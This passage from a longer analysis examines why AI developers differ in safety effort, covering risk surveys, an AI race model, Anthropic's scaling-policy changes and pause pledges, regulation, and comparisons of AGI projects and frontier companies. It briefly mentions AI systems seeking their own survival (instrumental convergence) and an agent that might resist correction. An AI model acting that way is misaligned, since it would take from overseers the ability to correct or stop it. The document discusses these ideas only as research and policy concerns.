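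Elon Musk is harder to fit into the theory. He has called AI "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization" (quoted by Scher and colleagues), yet the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at his company xAI. When he launched xAI in 2023, he suggested that an AI devoted to understanding the universe would probably favour humanity, because a universe with people in it is more interesting. Someone who expects curiosity to make an AI safe may see little need for expensive safeguards, even if he thinks other kinds of AI are very dangerous.

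Musk has also indicated that he joined the race because he believed it would happen without him, according to Scher and colleagues. That belief reduces the benefit he could expect from caution. If xAI took every precaution but had only a one-in-five chance of building the decisive system, the moderate's gain of 40 would shrink to 8, less than the cost. Someone who is sincerely afraid can therefore put less effort into safety because he believes others will go ahead anyway.

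### What AI researchers believe

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) has the newest survey results, from a panel of AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public questioned in May and June 2026. The institute asked about a catastrophe, caused by AI, that would kill more than 10 percent of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert puts the chance of this happening by 2100 at 10 percent if AI progress is rapid up to 2030, and at 2 percent if it is slow.

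Experts thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, compared with 35 percent from the public. In their written comments to the Forecasting Research Institute, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether early accidents would lead to protective rules before anything worse happened.

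An older survey reached far more researchers. In 2023, AI Impacts, a research group that has run the survey four times since 2016, asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 researchers who answered gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. A minority gave very high estimates, which raised the mean. The paper also reports that audience members surveyed before a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean of 50.5 percent. People who attend such an event are usually worried already, and the same may be true of people who start or join a safety-minded company.

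These numbers measure belief in the danger but not how much of the danger safety work would remove, which mattered just as much in the worked example. A researcher who put the danger at 5 percent would gain only 5 from even perfect safety work, which is half its cost. One who put it at 16.2 percent should pay for the work if it removed at least 62 percent of the danger. Both should pay if the stakes were high enough. The surveys therefore cannot show how many researchers' own views give them a good reason to support a large safety effort.

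Field's survey comes closer to linking belief with conduct, because it compares people in different jobs. He emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses, mainly from academics. Respondents rated several statements about AI from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
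| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Safety researchers were by far the most worried. People in industry were the most likely to call catastrophic risks overstated but the least likely to call safety work a waste of time. They may value safety work because it makes products more reliable, in which case a company could do a lot of it without believing in catastrophic risks.

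The groups are tiny. Safety researchers made up 9.3 percent of the sample, or about ten people, and judging by the decimals in their averages, probably only seven rated these statements. Most of them came through a single fellowship in AI safety. Field found that the respondents who knew least about safety research were the least concerned, and only 21 percent of all respondents had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems with different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Learning about the arguments may make people worry, but people who already worry are more likely to read them. A person's job is also a weak indicator of what their project does, since one company can employ both a worried safety researcher and a manager who refuses her requests.

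### Evidence from health precautions

Psychologists have better data on how beliefs about a precaution affect whether people take it, though the data come from health research. According to protection motivation theory, which Ronald Rogers proposed in 1975, people protect themselves when they think that a threat is severe, that it is likely to affect them, that the precaution works, and that they can carry it out. The theory also takes account of the precaution's drawbacks. The first three beliefs are close to the three parts of mission belief.

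*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Protection Motivation Theory* (Floyd, Prentice-Dunn and Rogers, 2000) combined 65 studies covering more than 20 health issues and about 30,000 participants. Believing that a precaution works had an effect of about 0.5 standard deviations, which means the average person with a strong belief in the precaution was more inclined to take it than about 69 percent of people with a weak one. Beliefs about how severe and how likely the threat was had effects of about 0.4 each. People's confidence in their own ability to take the precaution had the largest effect, about 0.9.

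If AI projects behaved like the people in these studies, believing that safety problems are tractable would matter slightly more than fear, and knowing how to build a monitor would matter more than either. However, many of the studies measured what people intended to do, not what they did. *Prediction and Intervention in Health-Related Behavior* (Milne, Sheeran and Orbell, 2000), a meta-analysis of 27 studies, found that belief that a precaution works correlated at about 0.3 with the intention to take it, but only about 0.1 with later behaviour. A correlation of 0.1 accounts for about 1 percent of the variation between people.

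The comparison with AI projects is also loose. Someone who wears sunscreen protects his own skin and can make that decision alone. Alder's monitor may mainly protect strangers, and its engineers need managers, investors and customers to accept the cost. These differences probably make belief an even weaker predictor of conduct in AI projects, although a founder who firmly controls a company may be able to act on his beliefs almost as freely as someone deciding whether to wear sunscreen.

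### Marketing, rationalisation and costly acts

Sceptics doubt that professed beliefs cause anything. A company may talk about catastrophe because such talk makes its product sound powerful and the company sound responsible. Its staff may be sincere, but they may have chosen the work because they found it exciting and well paid, and only later come to believe that it was necessary. Altman, who leads a company that is trying to build superintelligence, once called it "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" (quoted by Scher and colleagues).

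In *Anthropic*, his critical notes on the company's essay, Matuschak complains that the essay never discusses the incentives of the founders, funders or employees, all of whom would face strong pressure to speed up. He thinks that if Anthropic expects to resist that pressure, it needs to explain how. The founders' history gives the sceptics some support. Anthropic says in the essay that members of its founding team led the training of GPT-3, a large language model, before they started the company. Its belief that safety researchers need frontier models lets people with that experience keep building such models. The company concedes that its work on AI might have biased its expectation of rapid progress.

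Defenders reply that costly acts reveal what people believe, but this is true only if the act would be too expensive for someone who did not hold the belief. In the worked example, suppose safety work also brings publicity worth 3. The optimist would gain 4 in total for a cost of 10 and would still refuse, so paying would show that a company was not run by optimists. If the publicity were worth 12, the optimist would gain 13 and pay too, and outsiders would learn nothing about the company's beliefs. A public statement of concern costs almost nothing, so even a little publicity makes it worthwhile for optimists too.

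A sacrifice offered as evidence of belief also has to be separate from the safety effort itself, or the argument is circular. Some founders have given up good positions to start new organisations, which at least shows that they wanted something their old employers did not offer. MIRI's change of course is clearer evidence. It stopped making technical research its main work without knowing whether the donors who had paid for that research would pay for advocacy. In 2025, its first fundraiser in six years aimed for $6 million and fell well short, even with a matching grant. This makes it less likely that MIRI professed despair only to attract money.

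Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and gained an enormous audience, so Anthropic may have lost the chance to be first by waiting. Sceptics can answer that a small company might have had other reasons to wait, such as an unfinished product or too few chips to serve the public, and that the only account of Anthropic's motives is its own. Anthropic said it began to release Claude because the gap between its model and the best publicly available ones had narrowed.

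## The view that competition and law decide

On this view, leaders of AI projects respond mainly to what their rivals are doing and what the law requires, so a nonprofit and an ordinary company in the same position would take similar precautions. Anthropic's decision to release Claude would be a typical case, since its founders were presumably as worried about AI as before, but their competitors' behavior had changed.

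### A model of a race between AI teams

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the best-known version of the argument, a mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team can move faster by skipping precautions.

| Symbol | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| *n* | Number of teams | 2 or more |
| *c* | A team's capability | 0 to *µ*, all values equally likely |
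| *µ* | How much capability matters compared with skipping precautions | Above 0 |
| *s* | A team's safety precautions | 0 (none) to 1 (total) |
| *e* | Enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's success | 0 to 1 |

A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, so the losers' precautions make no difference to the outcome. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* ranges from 0, if the team doesn't care who succeeds, to 1, if it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

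Suppose Alder and Birch are the only teams, *µ* and *e* are both 1, and neither team knows how capable either of them is. If they take equal precautions, each has an even chance of winning. If Alder cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. That increase is worth about 0.01*s* to Alder, because it benefits from winning only if its AI is safe. But the cut also makes Alder's AI one percentage point more likely to be unsafe in the half of cases that Alder would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005.

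If both teams start at a safety of 0.8, the cut gains Alder 0.008 and loses it 0.005, so Alder reduces its safety. Birch reasons the same way. If both start at 0.3, the cut gains only 0.003, and they would do better to add precautions. They settle at 0.5, where the gain equals the loss and neither can do better by changing its own choice alone (a Nash equilibrium). The chance of disaster is then 50 percent, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25. If both had taken full precautions, each would still have had an even chance of winning, and its expected payoff would have been 0.5.

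For any number of teams in this position, safety settles at *µ* / (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1. Disaster is therefore more likely when there are more teams or more enmity between them, and less likely when capability matters more.

The result depends on what the teams know about each other. If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams take more risks to make up for it. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows, and its safety equals the lead divided by *e*. If *e* is 1 and Alder's capability is 0.7 to Birch's 0.4, Alder would choose a safety of 0.3. Birch could match Alder's speed only by dropping every precaution, which would make a disaster certain. If Birch's capability were 0.65, Alder would choose a safety of 0.05, and the chance of disaster would be 95 percent.

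The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of disaster, averaged over all the capabilities that the teams might have:

| Case | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
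| 2 teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that information makes the race more dangerous. They also found one case in which adding teams can reduce the danger rather than increase it. When teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

### Where form, money and belief would enter the model

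Legal form does not appear in the model. Money appears only as part of capability, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes as the speed a team could reach with its talent, money and other resources. When capabilities are public, extra money makes a leader safer if it lengthens the lead, but makes the race more dangerous if it helps a rival catch up. Every team in the model already accepts that its AI could cause a disaster and that precautions would prevent one, yet they all race anyway. The model therefore challenges the view that belief decides.

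But this does not show that legal form is unimportant, because Armstrong and colleagues assumed that all the teams want the same things. Suppose instead that Alder is a charity that cares only about a good outcome, whoever achieves it, so its enmity is 0 while Birch's is still 1. Armstrong and colleagues do not consider unequal enmity, but the result for two teams without information can be worked out from their other assumptions. Alder would take full precautions. Birch, with less need to hurry, would raise its safety from 0.5 to about 0.82, and the chance of disaster would fall from 50 percent to about 12 percent. So legal form could matter a great deal even in a race if it changed what a team wanted, though it is doubtful whether it does.

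Later models change other assumptions. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a team that ignores safety moves faster and saves money, but each corner it cuts raises the risk of a setback that hurts only itself. If that risk is large enough, carelessness is a bad strategy even for a selfish team. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance. They keep racing if the risk is low but not if it is high, and they find it harder to keep to a slower pace if they can't see each other's capabilities. This doesn't conflict with Armstrong and colleagues' result, though it seems to, because the two models cover different decisions. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team chooses its precautions once and may take more care if it can't see its rivals. Fudenberg and Koh's firms have to maintain a slower pace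 together, so each needs to see whether the other has kept its word.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that competitive position affects safety effort. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race. They responded to their opponent's earlier choices, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Their general attitude to risk alone could not explain these choices. However, the participants were playing a game and had no boards, customers or regulators.

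### When markets, courts and regulators reward safety

Drug companies, like AI developers, gain from reaching the market early, yet they have not raced towards disaster. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives as the most plausible explanation that regulators, courts and customers make safety failures expensive for the company that causes them. These pressures raise the minimum level of safety to which competition can push companies.

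Each of these pressures works only under certain conditions. Customers reward safety only if they prefer safe products and can tell which ones are safe. The company also has to know how dangerous its product is. Liability works only if victims can show who harmed them and the company can pay. A regulator has to be able to measure the danger, or its rules may be too strict or too weak.

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, thought AI met these conditions poorly. Two of their reasons resemble Hansmann's point about hidden quality and Hanson's about bankruptcy. They added that even a neural network's developers cannot fully explain its decisions, and that some harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, are too diffuse to blame on one company. Companies can also move to another country to escape strict rules. If one company suddenly made several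 years' worth of progress, it might profit from its advantage before customers, courts or officials could react.

Microsoft gave a practical example in 2018, when it asked for regulation of facial recognition. A company that builds safeguards against misuse of the technology pays for them, while much of the benefit goes to people who never buy the product. A law that made its competitors build the same safeguards would remove this competitive disadvantage.

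The pressure to race may also be weaker than in the model. Being first is not always an advantage, since later companies can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. And if the race has no end, a company with a long lead gains little by skimping on safety. To examine a bad case, Askell and colleagues assumed that companies seek only profit, but they did not think this was accurate.

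They expected companies to cooperate on safety more readily when they trust one another, all stand to gain a lot from cooperating and lose a lot from failing to, and have little to gain by cheating. A company must also be able to survive being the only one that keeps the agreement. This condition became the main issue when AI companies reconsidered their promises to pause.

### The retreat from pause pledges

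A pause pledge is a company's published promise to stop developing or releasing a model if it reaches a danger threshold. Anthropic made one in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. PC Gamer quotes the original text as saying that the company's system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the models outgrew Anthropic's ability to protect them. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the pledge as covering deployment as well as development.

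Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was more specific. If a model needed stronger security against theft and Anthropic could not provide it, the company would not train another model of equal or greater capability. Anthropic wrote that "we will pause training until we have implemented" the required standard. A footnote allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, or was about to, because Anthropic's models would then add little to the total risk. In that case, Anthropic promised to admit how large the risk was and to press the US government to act.

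In February 2026 Anthropic reorganised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) around the exception. The policy separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. It still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress.

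| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | To match or exceed their safety, delaying if necessary |
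| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The policy contains no promise to delay when close competitors have weak safeguards, which is the situation the race model describes. The first row also resembles the behaviour of the leader in that model, who takes as much care as the lead allows.

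Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It wrote that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Besides citing competition, Anthropic (2026) said in the announcement that its danger thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, partly because stronger models had appeared by the time such studies finished. Anthropic added that the political climate had turned against regulation and that some of the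 safeguards it might need were more than any one company could achieve alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which considered security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

Anthropic's argument about careless rivals conflicts with the race model. In the model's case without information, if one of three equally matched teams leaves, the chance of disaster falls from 67 percent to 50 percent, because the other two have less reason to hurry. Anthropic's conclusion requires rivals who would be careless even without competitive pressure. That may be true of real companies, but if it is, developers in the same situation differ in how careful they are, and competition cannot explain all of their conduct.

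The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some of the four had made their promises depend on competitors' conduct. Of the companies in the institute's index with a published safety framework, only xAI is not among the four.

This is probably the best evidence for the view that a project's situation matters more than its legal form. The four range from OpenAI, which a nonprofit foundation controls, to Meta, a listed company, yet all moved in the same direction within a few years.

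Four companies are a small sample, and they do not act independently. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to its own within months of its first policy, and companies may also follow one another in weakening their pledges. The panel that judged the pledges weaker also has strong opinions. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several panel members have serious concerns about advanced AI and that the institute has long campaigned on the subject.

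A company can also weaken a promise without putting less effort into safety. Anthropic's old policy had pushed it to build better filters against requests for help with biological and chemical weapons, which it put into use in May 2025 at what it considered a reasonable cost. The new policy adds public risk reports every three to six months and a published list of safety goals. According to Anthropic's record of policy revisions (Anthropic, 2026), the company tightened another restraint in April 2026, about two months after weakening its promise. It gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to ask for outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers.

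Even so, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such commitments worthless. The race model helps explain why losing the commitment to pause might matter even if Anthropic would never have needed to act on it. If Alder could bind itself publicly to full precautions, Birch would respond just as it did when Alder was a charity, and the chance of disaster would fall to about 12 percent. A promise that Alder can withdraw once a rival gets close gives Birch much less reason to relax. Anthropic stated explicitly in April 2026 that it can still pause whenever it thinks fit, but rivals cannot rely on that as they could on a duty to pause.

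By the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute observed that each proposal depended on several companies in several countries stopping together, and that nobody offered to stop first. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubted that Anthropic's call was genuine and thought its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to continue at full speed.

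### Anthropic's training delay

In September 2026, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom and that AI companies had to slow the improvement of their models so that work on the risks could keep up. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had acted alone and delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces the main passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. No incident had prompted the delay, which Anthropic wanted to use to improve the model's alignment and its protection against theft.

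Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay could use up almost half of it.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, measured the delay differently. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the group's model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks. He thinks this estimate is slightly low. The effect is small because Anthropic stopped one training run but not its research.

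Anthropic also said that, as an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help improve later ones. Lifland expects this to have a larger effect if the company keeps it up throughout a period of rapid progress, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Using the AI Futures Project's model, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Researchers lose little by waiting because they can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compared the plan to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon.

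These estimates do not cover every benefit the delay was meant to bring. Six weeks of better security could prevent a theft even if the model arrived only three days later than it otherwise would have. A measure of safety effort should also count what Anthropic gave up, as well as what the world gained, and by that standard the delay is considerable.

The six-week delay is also hard to explain if competition and law decide how much effort goes into safety. Anthropic's rivals had not stopped with it, and Amodei presented the delay as a voluntary step towards the laws he was proposing. Something inside the company, perhaps its leaders' beliefs, must have played a part. Defenders of the view can reply that six weeks is about as long as a company with a short lead could wait without falling behind, and that Anthropic may have hoped to influence legislation or improve its reputation. One decision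 by one company is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

After an earlier round of slowdowns, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a similar complaint about relying on companies' own decisions. He told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" and not only occasional choices to slow down.

### What a legal minimum could change

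A law can remove some of the disadvantage of being careful by making competitors take the same care. In the two-team race, suppose a law required both Alder and Birch to choose a safety of at least 0.8. Both would choose 0.8, the chance of disaster would fall from 50 percent to 20 percent, and each team's expected payoff would rise from 0.25 to 0.4. Both should therefore support the law, though neither would choose 0.8 if it expected the other to stay at 0.5. If the law covered only Alder, Birch would choose about 0.69 and the chance of disaster would be about 27 percent. Even this partial law would help, provided that Birch feared a disaster as much as Alder did.

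The first laws of this kind require less. In its February 2026 announcement, Anthropic said that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the codes of practice under the European Union's AI Act had started to require frontier developers to write and publish frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. Publishing a framework was a sign of concern when it was voluntary, but where the law requires one, we can infer little from it about a company's legal form or its leaders' beliefs.

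The contents of these frameworks can still differ widely. The Future of Life Institute found that companies published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who could stop a release. When Anthropic announced its new policy on pausing, it also said that it addressed the new requirements through its public documents, so a company can apparently comply without an unconditional promise to pause.

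A minimum for safety effort itself would narrow the differences more directly. In a hypothetical example, two nonprofits spend 6 and 10 percent of their budgets on safety, an average of 8 percent, and two companies spend 1 and 3 percent, an average of 2. If a law required everyone to spend at least 5 percent, the companies' average would rise to 5, and the gap between the two legal forms would fall from six percentage points to three. Someone who studied the projects only after the law passed would conclude that legal form had a modest effect, although the effect would be twice as large without the law.

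Such a law would work only if officials could tell real safety work from relabelled product development. Amodei's proposals for US legislation focus on companies' conduct instead. As Lifland quotes them, companies would have to assess the risks each time they began to train a frontier model or use one internally, and government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models. Independent evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees, and the government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei also suggests that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve its successors. Under rules like these, a company with reckless leaders would face the same tests as a cautious one, though the cautious one could still do more than required.

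Europe's record so far is a reason not to expect too much from regulation. The Future of Life Institute considers the European Union a leader in regulating AI safety, yet Mistral, the EU's leading AI company, came last of the nine in the index. Mistral told Axios that the grading penalises developers who publish their models for others to adapt, since the businesses that use those models can add their own safeguards. Mistral is also only one company, and the institute stopped collecting evidence in early June 2026.

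Companies can also influence the laws that govern them. Anthropic says that the principles behind voluntary frameworks, including its own, helped inform these early rules. If so, the beliefs of one company's founders may have affected the precautions of all its competitors. Comparing the companies would not reveal this influence, because it would have raised the standard for all of them.

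## What comparisons across projects show

A single company such as Anthropic can fit several explanations at once. Comparing many projects could help separate them, because each explanation predicts a different pattern.

| View | Projects that should do the most for safety | Result that would count against the view |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form decides | Nonprofits, and perhaps public benefit corporations | Ordinary companies that do as much |
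| Money makes safety possible | The richest projects | Rich projects that do little |
| Money crowds safety out | Projects with few investors or customers | Projects with many investors that do the most |
| Belief decides | Projects whose leaders think the danger is serious but soluble | Leaders with these beliefs who do little |
| Competition and law decide | Projects with a long lead or strict regulators | Large differences between close rivals under the same laws |

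The most useful projects to compare are those for which the explanations predict different amounts of safety effort. A nonprofit with worried leaders and a large safety team is weak evidence, because it fits nearly every explanation. A rich ordinary company with worried leaders is more informative. If it does as much safety work as a public benefit corporation, legal form becomes a less plausible explanation, although money and belief remain possible ones.

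Two organisations have compared enough projects to look for such patterns. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, surveyed projects of every size in 2017 and 2020. The Future of Life Institute grades a few leading companies in much more detail.

### The surveys of 2017 and 2020

*A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) tried to list every active project working towards AI able to reason across a wide range of domains. It found 45, most of them at universities or companies. The companies were more likely than the universities to be active on safety, contrary to what someone worried about the profit motive would expect.

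Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum repeated the survey in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2020) and found 72 projects in 37 countries. They searched journals, conference proceedings, the web, the company database Crunchbase and the code-sharing site GitHub. This wider search showed that at least 70 projects had been running in 2017, so the first survey had missed more than a third of them. Most of the projects new to the survey were small private companies.

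The field has changed almost completely since the surveys. Fitzgerald and colleagues left out groups that worked only on deep learning, the technique behind today's frontier models, unless they said they were trying to build general intelligence. Of the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute now grades, only OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta (then Facebook) had a project on the 2020 list. The researchers also checked Alibaba but found no qualifying project there.

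They read each project's website, papers and interviews and put it into one of four categories.

| Category | Rule | Projects in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Has dedicated efforts to address safety | 18 |
| Moderate | Acknowledges safety issues but has no dedicated efforts | 12 |
| Dismissive | Argues that the concerns are wrong or misguided | 4 |
| Unspecified | Public sources give too little information | 38 |

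Fitzgerald and colleagues call the 30 active and moderate projects "engaged", but a project can qualify by doing little about safety. They rated Facebook's project moderate because Facebook had helped found an industry partnership that expresses concern about safety, although the project itself showed no direct involvement. They gave the same rating to Monad, a small company whose founder thought nobody needed to worry about safety if the AI was properly built. Birch, the careless project in the earlier example, would also count as engaged, because it warns on its website that a capable agent might resist correction.

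The opposite error is also possible, because more than half the projects fell into the last category, and some of them may have worked on safety without publishing anything about it.

### Nonprofits, companies and universities in 2020

The table below covers the 59 projects whose only legal form is one of these kinds. The counts of engaged projects come from the survey's own analysis, and the counts of active projects come from adding up the survey's entries for individual projects.

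| Legal form | Projects | Engaged | Active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit | 4 | 3 (75%) | 3 (75%) |
| Company | 42 | 19 (45%) | 9 (21%) |
| University | 13 | 5 (38%) | 4 (31%) |

OpenAI is missing because it was already a mixture, a nonprofit that had set up a capped-profit company in 2019. The other 12 missing projects either were mixtures too, belonged to a government, or had no formal institution behind them.

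Three of the four nonprofits are engaged, compared with 19 of the 42 companies, but four is a small number. If legal form had nothing to do with engagement, the nonprofits would be like four projects drawn at random from all 46. Such a draw would include at least three engaged projects 27 percent of the time. It would include none 6.5 percent of the time, which is at least as unusual in the other direction. The sum, about 0.34, is the two-sided p-value of Fisher's exact test, so a gap at least this unusual would turn up by chance about one time in three.

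With only four nonprofits, the survey could hardly have given a clear answer. Even if all four had been engaged, the p-value would have been about 0.11, above the usual threshold of 0.05. If the true rates are 75 and 45 percent, a researcher would need about forty nonprofits and forty companies to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

The case for nonprofits looks stronger if only projects rated active on safety are counted. Three of the four nonprofits were rated active, against nine of the 42 other projects, which gives a p-value of about 0.05. But this result depends on the ratings of single projects. OpenCog, one of the three nonprofits, was rated active because of a statement that its AI should behave more ethically than any human being, which sounds more like confidence than a safety programme. If OpenCog were rated moderate, the p-value would rise to about 0.24. Trying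 several definitions and keeping the most striking result also produces false patterns more often than the p-value suggests.

The comparison between companies and universities is no firmer. Companies were slightly ahead on engagement and universities on active work, but chance could easily explain either gap. The reversal since 2017 came from the companies added in the second survey. Only four of those 29 were active in 2020 (14 percent), compared with five of the 13 companies from the first survey (38 percent). So whether companies look more careful than universities depends partly on how thoroughly researchers search for small companies.

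### Goals and size in 2020

The survey doesn't measure belief directly, but it records each project's stated goals for its AI. Of the 20 projects whose only stated goal was to benefit humanity, 11 were engaged on safety, compared with 4 of the 11 whose only stated goal was to advance knowledge. The difference is in the direction the belief view would predict, but it is not statistically significant (p is about 0.46).

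Wanting to help humanity is also different from believing that AI is dangerous and that safety work can help. Jeff Hawkins, the founder of Numenta, wrote that humanity's survival might depend on building intelligent machines, but he also said, "I don't see machine intelligence posing any threat to humanity." Fitzgerald and colleagues therefore classified his project as humanitarian in its goals but dismissive of safety concerns. Stated goals also vary with legal form. Of the 15 projects based at universities, 12 stated intellectual goals, while 26 of the 45 based at companies stated humanitarian ones.

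Even with a better measure, belief would predict engagement by definition, because a project counted as engaged if it merely acknowledged the danger. Researchers would have to compare belief with the narrower category of active safety work.

Project size is a rough guide to funding. The coders judged size mainly by full-time staff, but also considered money, publications and outside collaborators. Nine of the 19 medium or larger projects (47 percent), which typically had at least fifteen full-time staff, were engaged on safety, compared with 21 of the 53 smaller projects (40 percent). For active safety work, the figures were 37 and 21 percent. Both differences favour the idea that money makes safety work possible, but both could be due to chance.

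Two of the largest projects had each been promised $1 billion, the Human Brain Project by the European Commission over ten years and OpenAI by technology investors. Fitzgerald and colleagues found dedicated safety work at OpenAI but could identify none at the Human Brain Project. The amount of funding cannot explain that difference, which probably comes from what each project expected to build. The Human Brain Project, a university consortium, simulates the brain and wanted to study diseases and reduce animal experiments, whereas OpenAI had set out to build general intelligence and thought it might be dangerous. The other two large projects fit the same pattern. DeepMind was active on safety, and the researchers identified no engagement with it at Blue Brain, which simulates the brains of mice.

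### Nine frontier companies in 2026

The Future of Life Institute's index for summer 2026 covers far fewer organisations but has much better evidence about each. Seven experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, each graded the domains they knew well. The institute averaged their letter grades on a scale from 0 for an F to 4.0 for an A. The table also shows, for each company, the index's count of safety papers from January 2023 to May 2026 and its score out of 10 for whistleblowing policy.

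| Company | Legal form | Overall score | Safety papers | Whistleblowing policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation | 2.66 | 46 | 5.7 |
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation | 2.28 | 28 | 5.4 |
| Google DeepMind | Part of an ordinary company | 2.01 | 40 | 5.6 |
| Meta | Ordinary company | 1.32 | 9 | 4.7 |
| Z.ai | Ordinary company | 0.88 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Ordinary company | 0.87 | 4 | 0.5 |
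| xAI | Ordinary company | 0.65 | 0 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek | Ordinary company | 0.47 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Mistral | Ordinary company | 0.33 | 0 | 0.5 |

The two public benefit corporations hold the top two places and average 2.47, while the other seven companies average 0.93. At first sight, this suggests that legal form matters. Labels assigned at random would land on the top two companies 1 time in 36, or a little under 3 percent, because there are 36 ways to choose two companies from nine.

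That calculation is less persuasive because another label, whether a company answered the institute's questionnaire, matches the scores even better than legal form does. Five of the nine companies answered, and they hold the top five places. There are 126 ways to choose five companies from nine, so the chance of this happening at random is 1 in 126. Yet nobody thinks that answering a questionnaire makes a company careful. Companies with more to show have more reason to answer, their answers give the experts more evidence, and answering is itself one of the 37 indicators. Some label will match the scores of nine companies almost perfectly, and we can't tell from the match alone whether that label matters.

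### Explanations that count towards the scores

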